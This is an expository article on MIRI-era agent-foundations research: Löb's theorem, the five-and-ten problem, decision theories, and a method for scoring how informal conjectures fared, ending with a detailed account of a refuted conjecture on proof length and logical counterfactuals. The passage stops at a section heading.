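# How often informal conjectures in theoretical AI safety research later held up

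## The research programme and the logic it uses

Theoretical AI safety research uses mathematics to study how a machine more capable than its designers could reason and act reliably. From about 2010, a small group of researchers pursued a branch of it that draws on mathematical logic and decision theory. Many of them were connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They did much of this work on public web forums, and they often posted informal conjectures, which are claims made well before anyone could prove them and sometimes before every term was defined. A conjecture's author usually had a plausibility argument for it, meaning a reason short of proof, such as an analogy with a known theorem or a failed search for counterexamples. Some of the conjectures were later proved, some turned out to be false, and others dropped out of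 discussion. The frequency of each outcome is evidence of how much trust plausibility arguments deserve in a field that still relies largely on them.

### The institute and its forums

MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 and turned to mathematical research, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December 2014 it released a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including papers on idealised decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. MIRI later added the words "agent foundations" to the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second programme it was starting in parallel, and the name came to be used for the whole line of work.

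The discussion began before the agenda. Patrick LaVictoire wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), the welcome post for MIRI's new Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, that many of the forum's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written on LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality and related subjects. Academics whom the researchers had sent to LessWrong had wondered why decision theory shared a site with cryonics and Harry Potter. The new forum opened to the public on 18 March 2015, the day MIRI published *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Its moderators kept it narrow, and even general mathematical logic was off topic unless a contributor applied it to one of MIRI's problems. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, launching in beta in July and officially on 29 October, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry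 *AI Alignment Forum*.

Workshops supplied material for the forums. LaVictoire gave a talk at a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported, and expanded his notes into a primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. The primer explains why so many MIRI papers cite a theorem from 1955, which newcomers evidently kept asking. Its short answer, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem captures what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. A contributor to the forum wiki's page on *Löb's theorem* recalls, with a question mark, that the theorem was a major focus at MIRI from "maybe 2011 to 2016".

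Forum posts are dated, which makes conjectures much easier to trace. When MIRI announced two results on logical uncertainty in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, it pointed readers to Scott Garrabrant's forum posts as a record of how he had developed the results. The closed email group left no comparable public record, so some of the oldest ideas were probably stated before the earliest forum posts about them.

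### Why study reasoners that nobody could build

Most of the agents in this literature could never run, because they search through enormous numbers of proofs or hold beliefs about every sentence of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defend the practice with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a pure machine, because no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to build the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the end. Nobody can build the full tree, but it defines the problem that practical chess programs solve approximately, and without it, it would be hard to explain why a given shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein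 wanted the same kind of definition for general reasoning, because they thought testing alone was too weak a check on a system able to find strategies its programmers never imagined.

They concede that application came before theory in many fields, and claim only that this order is too dangerous for safety-critical work. Another worry is that an idealisation may remove the very thing researchers hoped to understand. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) grant that this can happen in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the same problems, and give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but it is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than that world, and may meet copies or predictions of itself there. The agent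 foundations researchers therefore allowed their agents unrealistic amounts of computing time but kept them as programs inside the world they reason about. Deterministic programs inside a formal system are also the easiest case to prove theorems about, which surely played a part in the choice.

### Three problems

Suppose a program has to state a probability for the sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7". Arithmetic settles the matter, but the program cannot carry out the computation. This is logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory has no room for it. If the reasoner's axioms prove a sentence φ, then ¬φ (not-φ) contradicts those axioms and must get probability 0; since the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, φ must get probability 1. Probabilities that respect all such logical relations are called coherent, and a coherent reasoner already gives every theorem probability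 1, however long its shortest proof. A sensible program with limited time would answer something near 10 per cent, having noticed that the digits of π seem evenly spread. MIRI adds a further demand. Given "this machine outputs an odd number" and "this machine outputs an even number", the program should learn to keep the two probabilities from adding up to more than 1, even before it can run the machine. (Logical induction, a method from 2016, gives up coherence at every finite stage and reaches it only in the limit.)

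The second problem concerns reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning or about that of agents as strong as itself. An agent that acts only after proving the action safe may have to decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule on faster hardware. It cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation because, as Soares and Fallenstein observe, it would then already know all the successor's choices, and the successor would not be smarter. It has to argue in general terms that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. Löb's theorem gives the precise sense in which logic forbids this argument. Reflective oracles, randomised devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device, belong to the same family of problems.

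In the third problem, an agent that knows its own source code must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The code is deterministic, so which bill it takes is a mathematical fact that the agent might be able to prove. To choose well, it needs to know what would happen if it took the other bill. But if the agent in fact takes the ten, "this program outputs 5" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and it is unclear what would follow from it. A statement about what would be the case if a mathematical fact were different is called a logical counterfactual, and no agreed theory of such statements existed when the agenda appeared.

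### Peano arithmetic and provability

Researchers usually made these problems exact by letting the agent reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms fix how zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication behave. To these it adds the induction scheme, one axiom for every formula φ:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1))) → ∀x φ(x).

There are infinitely many such axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them, and so whether a given list of sentences is a proof. PA is enough for reasoning about programs, though it looks too modest for an agent's whole view of the world. A run of a program is a finite pattern that a number can encode, and PA proves the correct output of every computation that halts.

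The same encoding applies to PA itself. Each sentence and each proof gets a code number. "The number n encodes a proof of the sentence with code m" is then a checkable relation between numbers, and PA has a formula for it. Putting "there exists an n such that" in front of that formula gives the provability predicate. Logicians write □A for the arithmetical sentence that A has a proof in PA, and PA ⊢ A for the fact that it has one. The difference matters throughout because □A can appear in PA's own proofs, while PA ⊢ A is a statement about PA from outside.

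*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, derives the main theorems from three properties of this predicate.

- (P1) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- (P2) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (P3) PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

P1 holds because PA can verify any particular proof. P2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B. P3 is P1 carried out within PA, and checking it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

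Consistency and soundness are easy to confuse. PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, or equivalently, if it never proves ⊥, a fixed falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0". PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound theory must be consistent, because it can't prove ⊥, but a consistent theory can still prove other false sentences, as an example below will show.

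### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

In the notation just introduced, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥. The theorem limits what PA can prove about itself, but it does not rule out other grounds for believing that PA is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that mathematicians may have perfectly good proofs of a theory's consistency that use means outside that theory.

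Adding □⊥, the sentence that PA is inconsistent, to PA as a new axiom gives a theory that is consistent if PA is, but unsound because the new axiom is false. If the new theory were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. What about a sentence equivalent to its own provability? Martin Löb's answer, whose history the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was far more general than the question:

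If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Anyone who trusts PA accepts every sentence of the form □A → A, meaning that if PA proves A, then A is true. Surprisingly, PA itself proves such a sentence only when it already proves A, which makes the sentence trivial.

The proof resembles the argument that uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" to conclude that Santa Claus exists, but with provability in place of truth. By a standard lemma, there is a sentence S such that PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A). Suppose PA ⊢ □A → A.

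1. From S → (□S → A), P1 and P2 give PA ⊢ □S → □(□S → A), and P2 again gives PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □A).
2. P3 gives PA ⊢ □S → □□S, so PA ⊢ □S → □A.
3. With the supposition □A → A, this becomes PA ⊢ □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so PA ⊢ S, and by P1 PA ⊢ □S.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. This is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is □A → A with ⊥ for A. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ ⊥, so PA is inconsistent.

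The same argument applies to the agent with the successor. Suppose both reason in PA, and let Safe(a) be the sentence that action a is safe. If the parent could prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action the successor might take, it could rely on the successor's proofs without seeing them. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a particular action only if it can also prove Safe(a) directly. The parent therefore cannot establish general trust in the successor's proofs, a problem the literature calls the Löbian obstacle. A practical agent would use probabilities rather than strict proof, but Soares and Fallenstein say that many of these obstacles carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic.

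Löb's theorem also holds inside PA, in the form PA ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A. Taking this as an axiom scheme, together with P2 and the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A, gives a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws of provability in PA that can be stated with □ and the ordinary connectives. Unlike PA, GL has a mechanical procedure for deciding which of its sentences are theorems. This makes it possible to calculate what certain idealised programs, known as modal agents, will do when they act on proofs about one another.

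### The five-and-ten problem

Back to the two bills. Write a for the agent's action, 5 or 10, and u for the money it receives. The universe is as simple as it could be: u = a. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent the following rule. Search for a proof, for some x and y among 0, 5 and 10, of the sentence

(a = 5 → u = x) ∧ (a = 10 → u = y).

If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. An agent that searches long enough always takes the 5, even though nobody would expect a proof that the 5 is worth more.

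Let P be the sentence (a = 5 → u = 5) ∧ (a = 10 → u = 0). Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, or some other proof with x greater than y, and will take the 5. Then u = 5, so the left half of P is true. The right half is also true, because a = 10 is false, and in standard logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is always true. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning about the agent's code can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P, so the agent does find a proof and takes the smaller bill.

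The proof in PA is correct. Its conclusion, "If I take the ten, I get 0", is vacuously true of this agent because the agent does not take the ten. The agent's mistake is to use that sentence as a guide to what would happen if it did. Researchers call this kind of proof spurious, and the error is stable because further reasoning only confirms it.

A reader's post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that "the agent proves P" can mean either that P has a proof somewhere in the theory or that the agent's search finds one. The argument works only if these are equivalent, which they are when the search has no time limit. For a search with a limit, the derivation must use a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of bounded length, and the conclusion holds once the limit is large enough.

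The obvious repairs do not fully solve the problem. The agent above takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. One repair removes this asymmetry by having the agent search for any proof that ranks the two actions and act on the first it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the proof favouring the 10 is very short. But if the universe is replaced by an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, that proof grows while the spurious proof favouring the 5 hardly does, so the agent can find the spurious one first. Switching from proofs to conditional probabilities does not help either. An agent certain that it will not take the 10 gives that action probability 0, so its expected payoff given that action is undefined (0 divided by 0).

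A more promising idea is to force the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the consequences from experience. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can mislead the agent, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, unpredictable theft might well benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think a one-off lapse worth punishing. But a settled policy of theft would lose the applicant the job, so the agent's random thefts teach it the wrong lesson about stealing as a policy.

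### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The interviewer example is a mild version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

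Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one takes it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value is 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The money is already in place, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box holds, so the theory recommends both. Its defenders accept that people who take one box end up richer but answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, evaluates whole policies, meaning rules that assign an action to every possible observation, and recommends the policy that looked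 best before any observation. The prediction depends on the policy, so UDT also recommends one box.

UDT and evidential decision theory agree about Newcomb's boxes, but they can differ once the agent has seen something. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose she draws a low card and will play only once. Showing it costs her nothing, so an agent that reasons from what it has just seen will show it. But Bob understands how Alice reasons, so if she would show a low card, hiding a card reveals that it is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent hides the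 low card and accepts the 25-cent loss because that was the better policy before the draw. UDT assumes that the agent's earlier self could list every situation that might arise and work out what each policy would lead to. An agent that is smaller than its world and still uncertain about mathematics can't fully do either.

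## Rules for recording a conjecture and its outcome

Researchers' claims about these problems varied widely in strength, from explicitly labelled conjectures to guesses made in comments about something else. The apparent outcome could also change. In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell announced a proof about "natural latents", variables that capture what two observed quantities have in common. In October two readers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, showed that one step was false, and in August 2026 Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof. A scorer would have recorded the conjecture as proved in September 2025, open that December and proved again in August 2026. Scorers who set the rules after seeing the cases can therefore get almost any success rate.

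### Four kinds of entry

The simplest entry is a claim that someone asserts is true. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) recall conjecturing that whenever a noisy natural latent exists to within some error, a noise-free one exists to within a comparable error. The word "comparable" is imprecise, but the claim is still either right or wrong, and they committed themselves to it.

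Authors who pose an open question and say which answer they think likelier commit to less than those who state a conjecture. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, had failed to prove or refute the same conjecture, but thought the numerical evidence favoured it. The August proof showed that they were right. Many open questions are posed with no indication of the likelier answer. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, asked whether a "uniformly coherent" method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences exists, and did not say which answer he expected. The answer turned out to be yes, which is no evidence about his judgement. Questions like this belong in a count of solved problems but not in a count of correct guesses.

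Expectations mentioned in passing are easy to miss. When Sam Eisenstat refuted a conjecture of Garrabrant's about proof length and counterfactuals, he remarked that a stronger variant of his counterexample would probably be tedious but straightforward to build. He then built it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), Lorell guessed from numerical tests that the best possible constant in his theorem was about 1.838. This constant is the factor by which the noise-free latent's error may exceed the noisy one's. A commenter has since put it at no less than 1.948, which would make his guess too low.

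The last kind is a hope that a research direction depends on, and it may not be a mathematical statement. Wentworth and Lorell expected their theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. A year later, a commenter who had spent heavily on computing to extend the new proof doubted that the problem mattered much to the wider programme. No counterexample can refute such a hope, but a scorer can record what the researchers said would follow from success and check later whether it did.

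### What to write down

Every entry needs the date and exact wording of the conjecture's first public statement, because retellings can change the claim. *Counterfactual Induction* presents the proof-length conjecture as an early attempt to define counterfactuals, but Garrabrant had offered only a sufficient condition and had said that it was not a definition. This affects the scoring because a definition must also be right about cases with no short proof, so a counterexample there would refute the retold version but not the original.

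A hope must be recorded with the date of the specific version of the document it comes from. In the first version of MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein wrote that theoretical advances would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. In the revised version, they wrote "markedly easier" and added that it was less clear whether the problems could be fully solved. A scorer who had only the revised version would think the original hope was more modest than it was.

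Authors rarely state their confidence as a number. The scorer should copy phrases such as "may well" or "probably" verbatim, since converting them to percentages would create data that the author never supplied. A prediction market can provide a dated number, but it is the traders' estimate, not the author's. For example, one commenter on Lorell's post opened a market on how low the proved constant would be by the end of September 2026.

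The entry should also include the argument for the claim's plausibility and the type of argument it is. For an open question, this is the argument for the favored answer. Expectations mentioned in passing often have no supporting argument, which should be noted in the entry. Arguments for hopes tend to address whether a result would be useful rather than whether it is true.

The hardest item to fill in is who could have refuted the claim. A conjecture that stands for three years has been tested only if capable people tried to refute it. Some potential critics had limited access. According to a reply in *Sphere packing and logical uncertainty*, people without full membership of the Agent Foundations Forum could link to their own writing elsewhere but could not post. A passing remark deep in a comment thread may have had no critical readers. Vagueness also limited who could refute a claim.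 Any competent mathematician can attack a fully defined statement, but a claim about "legitimate" counterfactuals can be refuted only by someone who shares the author's sense of that word.

### Outcome codes

Each entry covers a conjecture and its revisions, so a conjecture that fails in two versions counts once. Each entry gets one of seven codes.

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Proved as stated | Someone has proved the claim in its original wording. |
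| Proved after restatement | Someone changed the wording before any counterexample appeared, and the new version has a proof. |
| Refuted | The claim has a counterexample or disproof, and no revised version has a proof. |
| Refuted then repaired | A counterexample defeated the original, and someone later proved a revision that keeps its main point. |
| Answered in spirit | The exact statement is unsettled, or never existed, but a result does the job that the claim or question was meant to do. |
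| Abandoned | There is no answer, and either its proponents have said they have stopped or nobody has published work on it for five years. |
| Open | There is no answer, and the conditions for "abandoned" do not hold. |

An entry is resolved if it has any code except abandoned or open, so a refuted conjecture is resolved too.

The same codes work for a question about whether something exists, with "yes, such a thing exists" treated as the claim. A couple of weeks after asking about uniform coherence, Garrabrant made the definition more general in a second *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* post. A later post in the series proved that a particular method satisfies the new definition, and it credits the result mainly to Benja Fallenstein. No counterexample had forced the change, so the code is "proved after restatement".

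### Hard cases

Garrabrant deliberately left the main terms of the proof-length conjecture undefined. After Eisenstat found a counterexample, participants at another MIRI workshop produced a more precise version, but an update to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that Eisenstat had a counterexample to that too. When a vague claim is made precise only after a counterexample, its defenders can always say that the counterexample missed what the author meant. The best evidence of that meaning is the examples the author gave beforehand. If the counterexample works under the meaning those examples suggest, the original conjecture is coded "refuted", and only a proof of the revised version can change the code to "refuted then repaired". Neither version of this conjecture has been proved, so it stays "refuted".

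A result about a related object is harder to classify. The failed proof of 2025 relied on a lemma that resampling, which means replacing a latent with a random draw based on the observed data, does little damage as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Gillen and Harwood showed that the lemma was false. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) then proved a similar statement for a different measure, so the lemma counts as refuted then repaired. The natural latents conjecture itself does not count as "answered in spirit", because the people who cared about it kept looking for a proof in the original measure, which suggests that the substitute did not meet their needs. This case suggests that, in general, a related result answers a question in spirit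 only if the people who asked it say they are satisfied or stop asking because they are.

After someone claims a proof, the entry should stay open until a competent person other than its authors has read the whole proof or a proof-checking program has accepted it. Social signs of acceptance are weak evidence. Wentworth and Lorell closed their own bounty based on the 2025 proof and, according to a 22 August notice on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post about a related problem, claimed it themselves. Readers congratulated them, including one who posted a helpful plain-language summary of the theorem but mentioned having read only the recap.

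Proof checkers remove doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. For Lorell's 2026 proof, a reader had already formalised the same conjecture independently. Lorell's files, with a little connecting code, proved that version too, which is very strong evidence that Lorell's formal statement was the intended one.

Silence is probably the most common outcome. A thread may stop because its author lost interest, found a fatal flaw and never posted it, or solved the problem in private. Counting silence as failure would assume the second explanation, while dropping silent cases would overstate how often conjectures were resolved. Silent cases should stay in the total, marked "abandoned" or "open". If researchers proved four of ten conjectures, refuted one and left five unanswered, they proved 80 per cent of the resolved conjectures but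 only 40 per cent of the total, and a report should give both figures. The five-year limit is arbitrary, but a fixed limit at least keeps scorers from deciding case by case which silences to excuse.

### Searching the archives or starting from a list

The quick way to gather cases is to search the forums for words such as "conjecture", "open problem" and "bounty". Searching for "bounty" turns up *$500 Bounty Problem*, an April 2025 post offering money for a solution to the natural latents problem. People put up money for problems they already care about, so such cases get more attention than most. Searching for "conjecture" turns up the proof-length case several times, because its refutation and revival each led to new posts. Searching for "open problem" turns up a post on "thin logical priors", where the problem is to find a computable way to assign probabilities to logical facts that gives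 "reasonable" results in decisions. No proof could show that an answer is correct unless someone defines "reasonable".

If an author posted a guess once, worded it as "I suspect", and nobody took it up, none of these searches will find it. Searching therefore probably overstates the share of conjectures that reached an outcome. It is less clear whether it favours proofs over refutations, since both are memorable. Searching is a poor way to estimate percentages, though it is still a good way to find cases for close study.

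The alternative is to fix the list of conjectures before looking at outcomes. MIRI's technical agenda, released in December 2014, is the best candidate for such a list in this field. Soares and Fallenstein labelled fifteen problems in it, and the revised text has the same fifteen.

| Topic | Problem | Question in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What prediction problem does an agent face when it is part of its environment? |
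| | Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goals refer to inside its model of the world? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What account of "what would happen if" always identifies the best available action? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | If a deterministic program had chosen differently, what would follow for other programs? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete logical theories? |
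| | Logical priors | What starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory and possible to approximate? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about smarter agents without working out all their actions in advance? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust others that reason as it does, without paradox? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | How should an agent reason if it may be incomplete and dangerously flawed? |
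| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch preferences on demand without any incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
| | Domesticity | How can designers safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build layered models from sense data that suit ontology identification? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system find the dimensions that its training data neglect? |
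| | Operator modelling | How can a system model its operator accurately and extract the operator's preferences? |
| | Normative uncertainty | What ought one to do when uncertain about what one ought to do? |

Soares and Fallenstein called the last of these a philosophical problem and the other fourteen technical ones. The list gives a fairer denominator because they drew it up without knowing what would succeed. A forgotten problem counts as much as one that led to a famous paper. The list also cites a paper on each problem, so a scorer can start tracing it from a fixed document.

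For their list, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought allowed immediate progress, and left out areas where many others were already working, such as program verification. Both choices may make the success rate higher than it would be for the field's problems in general. The outcomes are also not independent, because Soares and Fallenstein thought that a general theory of counterfactuals would probably need an account of logical counterfactuals first. The list has only fifteen entries, so recoding one changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

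A more basic difficulty is that these are questions, and few of them can be answered yes or no. Most begin with "how" or "what" and presuppose that a good answer exists. Each is best scored as a hope that one does, which would be refuted by a proof that no answer can exist. A precise conjecture made while working on the problem needs its own entry.

### Traps in the archives

Links in old posts can break. A thread in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* reports that many decision theory posts had dead links to the Agent Foundations Forum. Readers had to rely on archived snapshots until the site's team repaired the links.

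Missing formulas are more dangerous because a reader may not notice the omission. One copy of Garrabrant's first post on uniform coherence has blanks in place of symbols. Its definition lists two conditions, but the proofs below it use a third. The lost condition was probably a formula with no words around it, like the first condition of his revised definition. Anyone who relied on this copy would record a different question from the one he asked.

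Comments can disappear too. The Alignment Forum's early software let authors erase a comment's text, though not delete the comment itself, and turn a published post back into a private draft. In the thread where Eisenstat first gave his counterexample, one participant could not see an earlier comment in the exchange and had to reply elsewhere. If only the replies survive, the scorer can reconstruct the claim from them but should mark the wording as second-hand.

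Later edits can add knowledge that the author did not have when making the conjecture. The 2025 natural latents post now opens with a notice that a step was invalid, but an older copy presents the proof as complete. Some copies of the uniform coherence question lack the later note that the problem is no longer open. A scorer should save and date the earliest copy, to record what the author claimed, and the latest, to record the outcome.

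## A refuted conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals

In May 2015, at MIRI's first introductory workshop on logical decision theory (listed in MIRI's *Research Workshops*), Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, proposed a test for recognising some true logical counterfactuals. For sentences φ and ψ, he conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

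The test addresses the problem that PA proves both implications, vacuously, whenever it refutes φ. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call counterfactuals with logically impossible premises "counterpossibles". Proof length looks like a promising way to separate sensible counterpossibles from absurd ones. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the 5, a proof that taking the 10 would have paid ten dollars needs only the rule for payoffs. A proof that taking the 10 would have paid nothing normally has to show first that the agent does not take it, which may mean following the agent's whole computation.

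Most participants nevertheless thought at first that the conjecture could not be right. They changed their minds after repeatedly failing to find a good counterexample, and these failures were the main evidence for the conjecture. They began to call it the "Trolljecture", and several were preparing posts about it when Garrabrant published it.

### Three undefined terms

Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. He could not define "legitimate counterfactual consequence", because a definition would have solved many of the open problems in decision theory and logical uncertainty, so he gave examples. One used the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A fast algorithm for the problem known as 3SAT would make the answer yes. So "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast algorithm", and "P ≠ NP"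 is not, whether or not P actually equals NP. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one.

Garrabrant could have defined "much shorter" by saying that there is some computable function f such that the conjecture holds whenever the longer proof's length exceeds f(n), where n is the length of the shorter one. But no single pair of sentences could refute this claim, because its defenders could always choose a faster-growing f. He preferred a claim that one example could refute, and suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until somebody found such an example.

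He also declined to name the formal system in which to measure proofs, because he did not want certain cases to count against the conjecture. In these cases, PA does not prove φ → ¬ψ but a stronger theory proves it quickly, and that quick proof is why people reject ψ as a consequence of φ. His choice mattered because the first counterexample is close to being such a case.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

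Eisenstat described a counterexample in a comment under Garrabrant's post, the day after he found it, and then simplified it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. It consists of an agent A and a universe U, each of which returns a number. If the letters also stand for those numbers, the definitions are:

- U = 10 if A = 1 and PA is consistent.
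- U = 0 if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent.
- U = 5 if A is not 1.
- A = 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and A = 2 otherwise.

The agent's proof search has no length limit, but PA can still express these definitions and reason about them.

The agent takes action 2, which is worth a certain 5, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would therefore be worth 10. Suppose its search found a proof of A = 1 → U = 10. PA could then prove what the agent's code does with that proof, so PA would prove A = 1 and therefore U = 10. But U is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The search therefore finds no such proof, and the agent takes action 2.

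This shows only that the agent is disappointing. The problem for the conjecture is what PA proves about the action the agent does not take. Let T be PA plus the assumption that A = 1 and U ≠ 0. The following argument works inside T.

1. Since A = 1 and U ≠ 0, the definition of U implies that PA is consistent.
2. Since A = 1, the agent's search succeeded, so □(A = 1 → U = 10).
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so □(A = 1).
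4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(U = 10). If PA also proved A = 1 → U = 0, it would prove U = 0 as well and be inconsistent, contrary to line 1. So PA does not prove A = 1 → U = 0.
5. The sentence A = 1 → U = 0 is the negation of the assumption that T adds to PA. Line 4 therefore means that PA cannot refute the assumption, which is the same as saying that T is consistent.

T has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent. Since T is just PA plus the added assumption, PA must refute that assumption, which means that PA ⊢ A = 1 → U = 0.

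PA does not prove the opposite implication, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. Adding the false axiom □⊥ (the sentence that PA is inconsistent) to PA gives a consistent theory, so there is a model, a mathematical structure in which □⊥ and all the axioms of PA hold. In that model PA proves everything, so the agent's search succeeds, A = 1 and U = 0. The implication is false in this model of PA, so PA cannot prove it.

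So only one of the implications has a proof, which satisfies "much shorter" on any reading. By the conjecture, the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. PA also proves that A = 1 implies PA's inconsistency, and does not prove the reverse, so by the conjecture PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. Eisenstat thought both conclusions plainly wrong. He allowed that someone might divide their belief between 10 and 0, but a good theory of counterfactuals should not assign certainty to the less plausible answer.

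Eisenstat's bounded version compares two proofs that both exist, which answers the possible objection that comparing a proof with a missing proof is a technicality. In this version, the agent searches only for proofs up to length n. The argument that T proves its own consistency still works, and as n grows the resulting proof of A = 1 → U = 0 has length O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of n. The proof is this short because it refers to the limit n without carrying out the search, and writing down n takes only about log n digits. PA can also prove A = 1 → U = 10, by running the agent to the end, showing that it takes action 2, and concluding that the implication is vacuously true. But this proof must be longer than n, since an agent that found one within its limit would immediately take action 1. Doubling n therefore doubles the minimum length of the proof of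 A = 1 → U = 10 but adds only a roughly fixed amount to the estimate for the proof of A = 1 → U = 0.

A better way to defend the conjecture is to question the choice of formal system. If we add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, A = 1 → U = 10 follows from the definition of U in a couple of lines. This argument is exactly why we are confident that action 1 would yield 10. Garrabrant had wanted to exclude examples in which a short proof in a stronger theory explains the intuition, so a defender could have argued that this one doesn't count. But that would have seriously complicated the conjecture, which would then have needed a rule for choosing the right theory. LaVictoire later tried to supply one.

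### Could the agent control arithmetic?

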